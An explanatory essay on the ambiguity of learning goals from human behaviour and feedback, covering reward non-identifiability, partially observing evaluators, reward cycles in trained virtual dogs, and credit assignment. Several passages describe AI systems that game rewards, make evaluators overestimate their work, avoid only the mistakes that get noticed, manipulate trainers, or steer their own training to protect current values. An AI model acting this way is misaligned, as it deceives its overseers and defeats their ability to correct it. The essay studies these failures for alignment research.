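Non-identifiability is often harmless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up post, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but a physicist could use either because their predictions are the same. Ambiguity about goals can matter more because people may want to build a machine that pursues them. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and refuses heroin. One account is that the coffee is a bad habit and the refusal is sincere. Another, from the comments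 on the post, is that the refusal is the mistake, since the person would want heroin after trying it. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour, but a machine that tried to help would act very differently depending on which it adopted.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to put a lower limit on the possible damage. Whatever the machine does, there is some goal under which its loss is at least half the largest that any behaviour could cause under any goal. Since every goal fits the observations, they can't rule that one out.

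### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually reject the angels because the theory is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two parts that choosing the simplest explanation won't identify the sensible pair of planner and goal, so this rule can't be relied on to rule out the navigator who wants to get lost. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

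Some useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Any pair of planner and goal that fits the behaviour already contains it, since running the planner on the goal produces it. A few more instructions can turn that pair into a useless one, with no goal and a planner that always produces the same behaviour. The useless pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits, provided the programming language can express these steps briefly.

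They then argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay, and a full account of this bias would have to include its exact size and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also draw the line between mistakes and preferences in different places, and even the same person draws it differently on different days.

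This part is weaker, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so even the shortest account of it could be very long. If the shortest way to produce people's behaviour is to describe their actual goals and biases, a preference for short programs would favour the sensible pair after all. Philosophers and economists have long failed to find such an account, which shows that it is hard to find, but not that a shorter account exists.

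The reversed pair is harder to rule out. A program that picks the lowest-scoring option can be as short as one that picks the highest, so preferring the simpler program gives almost no guidance about the sign of the goal. A trainer who gets the sign wrong will try to bring about the opposite of what the person wants.

### Adding assumptions about people

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few of them might be enough to work out the rest from data.

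Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work. But the same behaviour would fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take will choose the first explanation, but the missed deadline alone can't justify that choice.

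Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid listing human biases in advance, so they made the broader assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Under this assumption alone, a person who consistently pursues a goal still looks the same as one who consistently works against the opposite goal. To distinguish the two, they separately tried two further assumptions. One was that the person is close to optimal, which excludes a planner that always picks the worst option. The other was that the observer knows the person's goal on some tasks and can learn from those tasks how the person plans.

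The researchers tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by small rewards nearby. The program used a neural network to learn how each person planned, and then inferred their goals. This could work better than assuming the wrong biases. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and the errors it introduced far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In these tests, an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better.

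The same assumptions would resolve the ambiguity in the van's arrival record. A 74 per cent arrival rate fits both a crew that makes the right call 80 per cent of the time and obeys 90 per cent of calls, and a crew with figures of 20 and 10 per cent. If the trainer assumes that both crew members are right more often than not, only the first crew is possible. But that assumption is sometimes false. A crew with figures of 40 and 30 per cent arrives 54 per cent of the time, as does a crew with figures of 60 and 70 per cent, so the trainer would credit the bad crew with the good crew's figures.

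A few trips with a recording and a map would be a better basis, since the trainer would know who was right on those trips. The trainer would still have to assume that the crew behaves the same way when nobody is recording. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar weakness, because people probably have different biases on different tasks.

### Good work that leaves no trace

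In the server example, nobody knew the alternative outcomes. An evaluator can also lack information that the agent has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training in which a person compares pairs of attempts, a program infers a reward function from the choices, and an agent learns to maximize it. The usual method assumes that the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues instead suppose that the person sees only part of each attempt, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief.

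In one example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The evaluator sees only a log. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so it looks the same as not trying. A failure produces an error message. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but annoys the evaluator.

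Suppose the installation works half the time. Stopping after Python is worth 0, a quiet success 5, a success with a detailed log 4, and a failure −1. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent installed it. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

| What the agent does about NumPy | True value on average | Value to the evaluator on average |
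|---|---|---|
| Doesn't install it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Installs it quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing NumPy quietly is the best action, but the evaluator's choices rank it last. When the installation works, the agent gets the same 0.5 as for doing nothing, and when it fails, the agent gets −1. This is a reward reversal between installing quietly and not installing, even though the evaluator is honest and reads the log correctly. The agent learns to produce the detailed log because it has to prove it did the work.

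Raising the evaluator's trust in silent logs doesn't encourage the agent to attempt the quiet installation. A silent log would get a higher value, but the agent can get one every time by doing nothing, while a quiet attempt sometimes ends in a visible error. In this example, the agent learns to skip installing NumPy once that trust rises above 30 per cent.

Lang and colleagues call the detailed logging overjustification. An overjustifying policy makes the evaluator underestimate the agent's work less than the best policy would, but it also achieves less of what the evaluator wants. They compare the agent to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next, but uses the whole hour to explain. The adviser ends up better informed about last week's work, but they have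 no time left to discuss the next steps.

They also prove that when the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must involve overjustification, deceptive inflation (scoring well by making the evaluator overestimate the work), or both, provided the best policy doesn't look equally good.

### Working backwards from the evaluator's beliefs

A training program could correct for the evaluator's beliefs if it were given them. In the NumPy example, comparisons between other logs show how much a visible failure lowers the value, which lets the program calculate that stopping after Python has a value of 0 on this scale. The silent log's value of 0.5 must then equal 0.1 times the value of a quiet success plus 0.9 times 0, so a quiet success has a value of 5. The program can therefore identify the quiet installation as the best option.

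This calculation doesn't always have a single answer. Let G be the true value of every possible attempt. Lang and colleagues prove that another set of values, G̃, would lead to exactly the same choices whenever

G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant added to every attempt, so it doesn't affect which one is best. G′ is any change in the values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for the individual stages of an attempt. If the only such change is zero, the ambiguity disappears. Otherwise it remains, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs.

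Lang and colleagues tested the correction, which takes account of the evaluator's beliefs, on simulated evaluators in four settings. It found the best action in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. In the setting where the correction failed, the agent was installing a graphics package, and successful installations left the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices could reveal only a weighted average of the values of success with error messages on and success with them off. One of the three successful settings had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

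The program also needs a fairly accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. When no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in that model causes only a small error in the inferred values, but the error that the correction can tolerate may be small. If the NumPy evaluator gives a silent log a 10 per cent chance of meaning success and the program assumes 15 per cent, it infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.15 ≈ 3.3. The quiet installation then appears worth 1.2 on average, less than the 1.5 for the detailed log, and the agent goes back to overjustifying. In this example, the correction fails once the assumed chance exceeds 12.5 per cent.

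*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, because real evaluators don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. The evaluator thinks a piece of work has certain qualities to certain degrees, attaches a value to each quality, and adds them up.

One of their examples is a person who scores code on its validity and simplicity and on whether it contains syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. The person scores four pieces of code and believes none has a vulnerability, but one does. Because of that belief, the scores are the same whether the person hates vulnerabilities or likes them. A program that tries to infer the person's values could end up rewarding code that contains vulnerabilities.

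One more piece of code can resolve the ambiguity if the person notices its vulnerability. Suppose the person gives 1 point to code that seems valid and otherwise unremarkable, and −4 to similar code with an obvious vulnerability. The program can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5, and then correct the score of the code with the unnoticed vulnerability from 1 to −4. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible piece of work are a weighted combination of the features that the person believed they saw in the examples.

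The program can make that correction only if it has information showing that the code contains a vulnerability and that the person missed it. Lang and Forré show that the program can use a broader model of the person's thinking instead of an exact one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model could, and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet, because a model that allows for more possibilities can leave more of them open. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

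## What human teachers mean by praise and punishment

A teacher who sees everything a learner does and knows exactly which action deserves credit can still teach the wrong lesson, because the learner has to work out what the feedback means. Praise may be a reward for the learner to maximize, or it may mean that the action was right and should be repeated even if no more praise follows.

In *Social is special* (2017), Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way. If he had only wanted the praise, he should have stopped once it ended. Ho and colleagues argue that Allen took the praise as information about what good writing is. Habit could also keep him going for a while, so better evidence has to come from tasks in which people would behave differently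 depending on whether they treat praise as a reward or as information.

### Two ways to learn from the same feedback

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) express both readings as learning rules. The teacher responds to each action with feedback f, a number from −1 (severe punishment) to +1 (generous reward).

A maximiser treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It values action a in situation s at

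Q(s, a) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

and picks the action with the highest value. Here fₜ is the feedback for the action itself, and the rest is the most that the learner can expect to collect afterwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts.

An interpreter treats feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher has in mind, written π*. After a history h of actions and feedback, it works out how probable each candidate behaviour is with Bayes' rule:

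P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × … × P(fₜ | sₜ, aₜ, π*)

P(π*) is the probability, before any feedback, that the teacher wants π*. Each further term is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would have responded to a given action as this teacher did. The interpreter then takes the action that is most likely to be right.

Suppose two behaviours are equally likely to be correct, only one of them includes a left turn, and the teacher's feedback has the right sign nine times in ten. If the learner turns left and gets praise, the probability that the behaviour with the left turn is correct rises to 90 per cent. A second round of praise raises it to about 99. More praise raises it further, but is never evidence that the learner should go back and repeat the turn.

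If the task ends after one choice, both learners pick whatever gets praise, so an observer can't tell them apart. Their behavior can differ if they can return to a place where they have already earned praise.

### The dog on the garden path

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) uses a task of this kind. A virtual dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and has to reach a house in the top-right corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden, which the dog should avoid. The correct steps are up, up, right and right.

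Suppose the owner gives +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one. The dog earns a total of +4 by going straight home. It could also go up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. On that lap it gets +1 for each of three steps along the path, −1 twice in the garden and +1 for leaving the garden. The total is +2, and the dog can repeat the lap forever. A loop that returns the learner to where it began with a net gain is called a positive reward cycle.

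On the tile next to the house, a maximiser with γ = 0.9 assigns a value of 1 to going in and 1.89 to turning back, because turning back also brings feedback from all the later laps. So it prefers an action the owner always punishes to one the owner always praises. The owner has made no mistakes, and Youden's index for the feedback on that step is at its maximum. The reversal appears only when the learner adds up the feedback, and an interpreter given the same feedback learns to enter the house.

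An owner who wanted to train a maximiser could praise only the arrival, or give less praise for each right step. If each punishment is −1 and later feedback counts in full, the lap no longer gives a net reward once the praise for each right step is below 0.5. The owner could also make the praise for each bit of progress equal to the punishment for moving back the same distance, so that every loop adds up to zero.

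Ho and colleagues showed 39 online participants 24 different dogs, each taking one step, which together covered every possible move. Participants responded on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Their responses to the six steps of the lap added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. Most participants also thought that dogs care about such totals, with about nine in ten saying that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to nothing at all.

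The participants' feedback mostly fell into two patterns, with 17 people in each. One group praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other praised any step onto the path, even if it led away from the house, so a maximiser could earn praise by pacing back and forth. An interpreter could not learn which way to go from equal praise in both directions either. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a maximiser.

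In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance, so it improved whatever the participants did, although none rated it as completely unresponsive. On the last day, the dog walked the lap. The average total was lower, at +0.67, and was positive for 24 of the 37 participants. They had praised the dog less as it improved, but they hadn't stopped praising it.

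The 2019 article reanalysed both experiments and added new ones. In one, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the lap, and the average total fell to +0.19, too close to zero to count as a gain. Tapering praise may therefore remove the reason to circle on this route after enough training. But participants were still praising the intermediate steps, and an owner trying to prevent circling would not have needed a week.

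Ho and colleagues also tested whether the words on the scale mattered, since scolding, unlike a shock, is a message. They gave 40 people a scale of purely physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale of purely verbal ones. Feedback from 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group contained a positive reward cycle.

### Teaching a learner that responds

People might change their feedback if they saw the dog exploiting it, but a dog with fixed moves can't do that. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner responded to feedback. Each person spent ten game days training one of six programs (four maximisers and two interpreters). A day ended when the learner reached the goal or took ten steps. In the first experiment the dog acted at random a fifth of the time, and in the second it never did. In the third,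 the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Maximisers and interpreters both learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at teaching the interpreters to finish the task. Many of the maximisers stayed outside and collected praise. They could learn the task, because a simulated teacher taught all six programs by giving a large reward for arriving and punishing steps that went into the garden or backward.

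The participants did not reduce their praise for maximisers any more than for interpreters. In the first experiment, they praised maximisers that planned ahead with a map of the garden slightly more than those that learned by trial and error. The planners were also harder to teach in all three experiments. Programs that were better at maximising feedback were generally worse at learning what their teachers wanted.

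These results are strong evidence that people's feedback does not suit a learner that maximises reward, at least in a small garden, but weaker evidence about what people believe. The participants were online workers teaching a cartoon, and ten short days may have been too few for them to notice the problem, work out its cause and try something else. Ho and colleagues point out that the two uses of feedback can also mix, since a treat is a natural sign of approval only because dogs like treats. They leave open whether parents create such cycles and whether real children exploit them.

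Adults seem to think of punishment as a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) found that people expect a punishment to work just as well if it leaves the offender no worse off, as long as it conveys its message. This is only what people expect, and such a punishment might not actually work as well.

### A learner that ignores later praise

The simplest way to stop a program from circling is to set γ to 0. Knox and Stone (2009) did this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* with a system called TAMER, which learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. On the tile next to the house, TAMER would go in (+1) rather than turn back (−1), because it ignores any reward it could collect from later laps.

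Knox and Stone argue that the program doesn't need to look ahead because an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. This moves most of the credit assignment from the program to the trainer, so it works only if the trainer knows which actions are good. Their later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describes reward cycles as a "positive circuits" problem and traces it to people's habit of giving more reward than punishment. But a program that ignores the future can't use praise it has received in one place to plan a route there from somewhere new.

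After each response, a simple version of TAMER moves its prediction Ĥ part of the way towards the feedback:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(f − Ĥ(s, a))

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The rule works best if an action gets about the same score each time the learner does it. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that people would raise their standards as the learner improved, and they chose a method that could follow gradual changes.

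### The same step, praised and punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it with another virtual dog. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, a middling dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant first learned which kind of dog they had, then watched it behave that way twice. On the third attempt, every dog took the middling route. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

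The table shows the results alongside each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's current average. The bad, middling and good routes have illustrative values of 0, 6 and 10.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Learner's average | Advantage of the middling route | Mean feedback for its first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Middling | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
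| Good | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

Participants praised a step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it was a decline, so their feedback can't be a fixed score for the step. The advantage explains why they praised the bad dog and punished the good one. It fits the middling dog less well, because participants punished that dog even though a dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero. They may have been comparing the dog with the progress they had hoped for by the third attempt. The difference between the middling and good groups could be due to chance.

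The advantage also fits some habits of human teachers. Praise fades as a learner masters an action, because the action becomes what the learner usually does and its advantage falls to zero. Larger improvements get stronger praise. A teacher can reward a clumsy first attempt and punish the same attempt later, as animal trainers do when they teach a difficult trick in stages. This last habit looks like inconsistency or a mistaken punishment to someone who expects each action to have a fixed score.

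### How COACH and TAMER handle fading praise

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, on this idea. Its basic form is the policy-gradient update with the person's feedback in place of the advantage. It does not try to maximise total praise or store a score for each action, and the policy stays the same when the person is silent. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the learner settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

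They then trained a small wheeled robot to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at two that combined simpler skills, and it tended to forget old skills when it learned new ones. One researcher, who knew how both methods worked, did all the training, so the comparison shows what a skilled trainer could do with each.

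They also found a way to make TAMER unlearn a correct action by praising that action. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

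For example, suppose the burst of rewards has left TAMER predicting 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer then gives a single reward of 1 for staying, TAMER lowers its prediction because 1 is less than 5. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction becomes 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, so moving forward now has the higher score. COACH would have made staying more likely, because in COACH any positive feedback strengthens the action.

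Fading praise can therefore harm TAMER's learning, because TAMER compares weak praise for one action with strong praise that the person gave for another under an easier standard. Complete silence does no harm, since TAMER skips the update when it gets no feedback. COACH never makes that comparison. If a person becomes stricter about every action in a situation by the same amount, the change cancels out of COACH's average update, just as the learner's average reward b dropped out of the earlier derivation.

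COACH also has a weakness, because people have to judge how the learner currently behaves and can only estimate this from the actions they have seen. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) report in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that, with simulated feedback, whether each of these methods converged depended critically on whether it received the kind of feedback it assumed. If a person gave fixed scores, COACH could strengthen a mediocre action because its score was above zero.

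### Feedback that arrives late

A learner can attribute even clear feedback to the wrong action, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to what they see. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more choices by the time the trainer's feedback arrived.

TAMER allowed for the trainer's delay by dividing each response equally among the actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. Suppose the robot turns towards the ball, starts to turn away half a second before the trainer presses the button, and is still turning away when the praise arrives. Half of the praise then goes to turning away. If the robot usually turns away at that point, the praise will keep being misassigned in the same way, and more practice won't average out the error.

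COACH assigned feedback to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave a decreasing share to the actions before that. For ordinary feedback, the share halved about every half-second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could credit a long stretch of behaviour with one button press. By choosing a button, the trainer also chose how far back the credit reached, which an ordinary reward doesn't allow.

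Assigning feedback to earlier actions can't correct for feedback that comes early. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier study in which people gave rewards in anticipation of good actions. A program that assigns each reward to what the learner was doing half a second earlier would credit whatever came before the action the person was hoping for. Slowing the task down, where possible, helps with late feedback. Knox and Stone found that a gap of several seconds between actions gives people enough time to respond to each one.

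### What silence means

Teachers often say nothing, and a learner has to interpret that too. Silence is mild criticism from some teachers, who praise right actions and ignore wrong ones, but approval from others, who speak up only when something goes wrong.

Loftin and colleagues describe a teacher with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The chances of silence are then:

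- after a right action, (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻;
- after a wrong action, εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

A teacher who focuses on rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, stays silent after 14 per cent of right actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones. If the learner thought an action had an even chance of being right, silence should lower that chance to 14 per cent. With a teacher who focuses on punishments, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, silence should raise it to 86 per cent. When μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information. A learner that assumes the wrong kind of teacher will draw the opposite conclusion from the one it should.

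Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats off a field. In 125 of 227 sessions, the volunteers mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, and in 93 they usually responded to both. They relied mainly on punishment in only 6 sessions and were mostly silent in the other 3. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where teaching by reward is common. When paid online workers trained the same dog, they used both rewards and punishments in 151 of 178 sessions and focused on rewards in only 25. What a trainer's silence usually means therefore depends on who is teaching.

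A program can learn a teacher's habits during training. If explicit feedback has already shown which action is right in some situations, the program can check whether the teacher's silences there follow right actions or wrong ones. In a study with 26 volunteers who completed at least one session, a program that did this learned the full task in fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. In another study, the version that ignored silence got every response right in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two programs that treated feedback as a numerical score and averaged it. The dog's choices in that study didn't affect which rat came next, so reward cycles can't explain the gap.

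Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people watch videos of the game Pac-Man and judge the player's moves. The participants were silent about 30 per cent of the time. A program that treated silence as approval learned faster than one that treated it as criticism, even when participants had been told that silence would count as criticism. This doesn't show that they meant to approve, because the moves in the videos were better than random, and a program that treated them all as good did better than one that treated them all as bad.

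The same study compared human teachers with a simulated teacher built around a single winning strategy. The simulated teacher punished any move that differed from that strategy, including moves that belonged to another winning strategy. On one board, the program averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. The simulated teacher still helped because many of its judgements were correct, but it punished good moves that people did not, because people recognised more than one good strategy.

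### Comparing whole attempts

People who rate language models often compare two answers to the same prompt instead of scoring one answer at a time. This removes the effect of changes in a rater's standard. If feedback follows the advantage, that standard is the learner's average, which is the same for both answers and cancels out when the rater compares them. Suppose a rater gives two answers 7 and 5 in January, and would give the same answers 4 and 2 in June after getting used to better models. The gap is 2 both times, but a program that pooled the separate scores would rank the worse answer, scored in January, above the better one, scored in June.

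Comparisons don't settle whether feedback is a payment or a comment, however. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe a widely used method in which a person chooses between two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The program assumes that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards for the steps in each clip. As in the NumPy example, an agent then learns to maximise the rewards that fit the person's choices, which treats those choices as statements about quantities.

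Suppose people watching the dog choose between clips by counting the right steps and subtracting the wrong ones. Rewards of +1 for each right step and −1 for each wrong one would fit their choices, and the lap through the garden would again total +2. If the clips are the same length, rewards of +0.5 and −1.5 would fit equally well, because they lower both clips' totals by the same amount. But the lap would then total −1, and the dog would go home. The people's choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show which rewards the program should use. An agent that collects a reward at every turn of a long task might find a similar loop to repeat, which a language model that writes one answer and stops can't do.

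## Which belief, goal or habit a reward strengthens

A reward has to change something inside the learner, whatever the teacher means by it. One action can draw on several beliefs, goals and habits, and feedback on the action doesn't show which of them needs to change.

Suppose an assistant program is tidying a user's folder. It finds two files called "budget", wrongly assumes that the second is a copy of the first, and deletes it. The user loses this year's figures and punishes the assistant. The goal of tidying was fine, and so was acting without asking, because the user had told the assistant to go ahead, so only the belief about the files was wrong. The punishment could correct that belief, but it could also weaken the goal of tidying or make the assistant avoid acting at all.

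### One punishment, several lessons

A small model shows how the update spreads. Suppose three weights contributed to the deletion: one for treating files with the same name as duplicates, one for tidying, and one for acting without asking. The logistic curve from the chess example turns the sum of the weights into a probability. The assistant starts with a 50 per cent chance of acting in each situation below. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the punishment lowers each weight by 0.5.

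| Situation | Weights involved | Chance of acting after the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that shares another file's name | Matching names, tidying, acting | 18% |
| Renaming files in a messy folder | Tidying, acting | 27% |
| Booking a routine meeting | Acting | 38% |

The update lowers every weight that contributed, including the two that weren't at fault. Later experience can correct this. If the user rewards the assistant for renaming messy files, the weights for tidying and acting recover, while the weight for matching names stays low. But this works only if the assistant meets situations that involve some of the weights and not others. If it only ever deletes same-named files from messy folders, the three weights rise and fall together, and more practice can't separate them.

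To find out what the assistant learned, the user needs situations where the possible lessons lead to different behaviour. The next table adds a fourth possibility, that the assistant has learned to avoid complaints.

| Test | Corrected the belief | Tidies less | Avoids acting | Avoids complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, different contents | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both |
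| Two identical files | Deletes one | Keeps both | Keeps both | Deletes one |
| A routine meeting to book | Books it | Books it | Asks first | Books it |
| Same name, different contents, in a folder nobody checks | Keeps both | Keeps both | Keeps both | Deletes one |

The user would most naturally try the first test, but it can't distinguish any of the four. A log showing that the assistant compared the files before deciding would also help, if it accurately records the assistant's reasoning. Ordinary behaviour often won't be enough to tell them apart. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* points out that systems with different objectives can act alike on nearly all everyday inputs and still differ in rare cases that matter.

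### Rewards that fit several values

In *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes discusses future AI systems that would learn in roughly the way Byrnes thinks the brain does. These would have a world model, which learns how things work, and a separate value function, which learns from reward how good each plan is. With this design, the assistant could correct its belief about the file by finding out what the file contained, while the punishment would change how it valued plans. Policy-gradient training of a language model doesn't make this separation, because the reward can change any of the weights.

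Even with the separation, the system can learn the wrong value function, because many value functions fit the same history of rewards but disagree about new situations. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If the trainer has caught every lie so far, both fit the history equally well. A value function that values the reward signal itself fits every possible history. The ambiguity matters more for a capable system, which will think of plans unlike any it has tried and has to judge them by their resemblance to old ones.

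The learner can also be mistaken about what caused the reward. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, the victim will flinch at Jessa in future. Byrnes calls this a credit assignment failure and gives human superstitions as another example. Such failures can also happen when the learner lacks the right concept. If an assistant has no concept of a file that someone still needs, it can't associate the punishment with such files, so it may become wary of budgets instead. A system that understood its own training might cause these failures deliberately to protect its current values from change.

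Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and believes that such rewards always produce badly misaligned general AI. Byrnes states this belief in the post without defending it, but argues for it elsewhere. The alternative to a behaviorist reward is one that also depends on the system's thoughts, which would require some way of reading them. Byrnes also warns against extrapolating from language models, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. Experiments on language models are therefore only indirect evidence about the systems Byrnes has in mind.

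### Feedback that reaches only the outputs

Abram Demski, who told the story of the chief executive's bonus, distinguishes partial from complete feedback. The distinction comes from logical induction, a mathematical model of reasoning in which imaginary traders bet on statements. The market prices serve as the system's probabilities, and traders who bet well gain money and influence.

With partial feedback, the trainer can settle only some of the statements, such as how much reward arrived. The others belong to internal hypotheses, which gain or lose influence only through their predictions about the statements the trainer can settle. With complete feedback, the trainer can add any trader to the market. This lets the trainer act on the internal hypotheses too, because a new trader can work out what an unwanted trader will buy and bet the same amount against it.

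Demski argues that partial feedback can never rule out every unwanted hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, one such hypothesis is that whatever the trainer will reward is good. It predicts the reward as well as the intended hypothesis does when the trainer judges correctly, and better when the system has fooled the trainer, so no reward can count against it. The user with the deleted file has this problem, since punishing every bad deletion they discover can't discourage the assistant from making deletions that nobody will notice. With complete feedback, the user could directly oppose the aim of avoiding complaints.

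Demski presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The trainer still has to know which hypotheses to oppose, and a hypothesis that already has enough influence might manipulate the trainer into supporting it. A neural network also has no market to which a trainer could add a trader, so the proposal is more a goal for designers than a method they can use.

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes objected, among other things, that the scheme mixes up beliefs and desires. If a trainer pushes a belief away from the truth, the process that makes the system's predictions accurate will keep pushing it back. For example, an assistant whose user had persuaded it that no two files are ever identical would keep finding identical files. Byrnes did not object to feedback that selects between self-fulfilling predictions. Someone who expects to stand up, and therefore stands up,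 has predicted correctly, and so has someone who expects to stay seated and does. Evidence can't determine which of these predictions to make, so Byrnes would describe selecting one as setting a preference.

Demski also argues that any sufficiently rich set of hypotheses includes some that use their predictions to influence the world, and that feedback can't rule these out. Byrnes doubts that a powerful AI needs such a rich set. The AI's world model could belong to a class too simple to contain hypotheses with goals of their own, and its agency could come from the system as a whole. Current language models are closer to Demski's assumption, because their developers don't restrict them to simple models of the world.

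### What the learner was doing when the reward came

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, looks at how a reward changes the network rather than which hypotheses fit the rewards. Turner thinks a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the reward strengthens those computations. It doesn't create a desire for the button to be pressed, even though such a desire would fit the past rewards perfectly.

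Turner's argument is about policy-gradient and similar methods, and it is controversial even for those. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner conceded in 2025 that language models may already have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because the text they were trained on discusses it, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen those thoughts.

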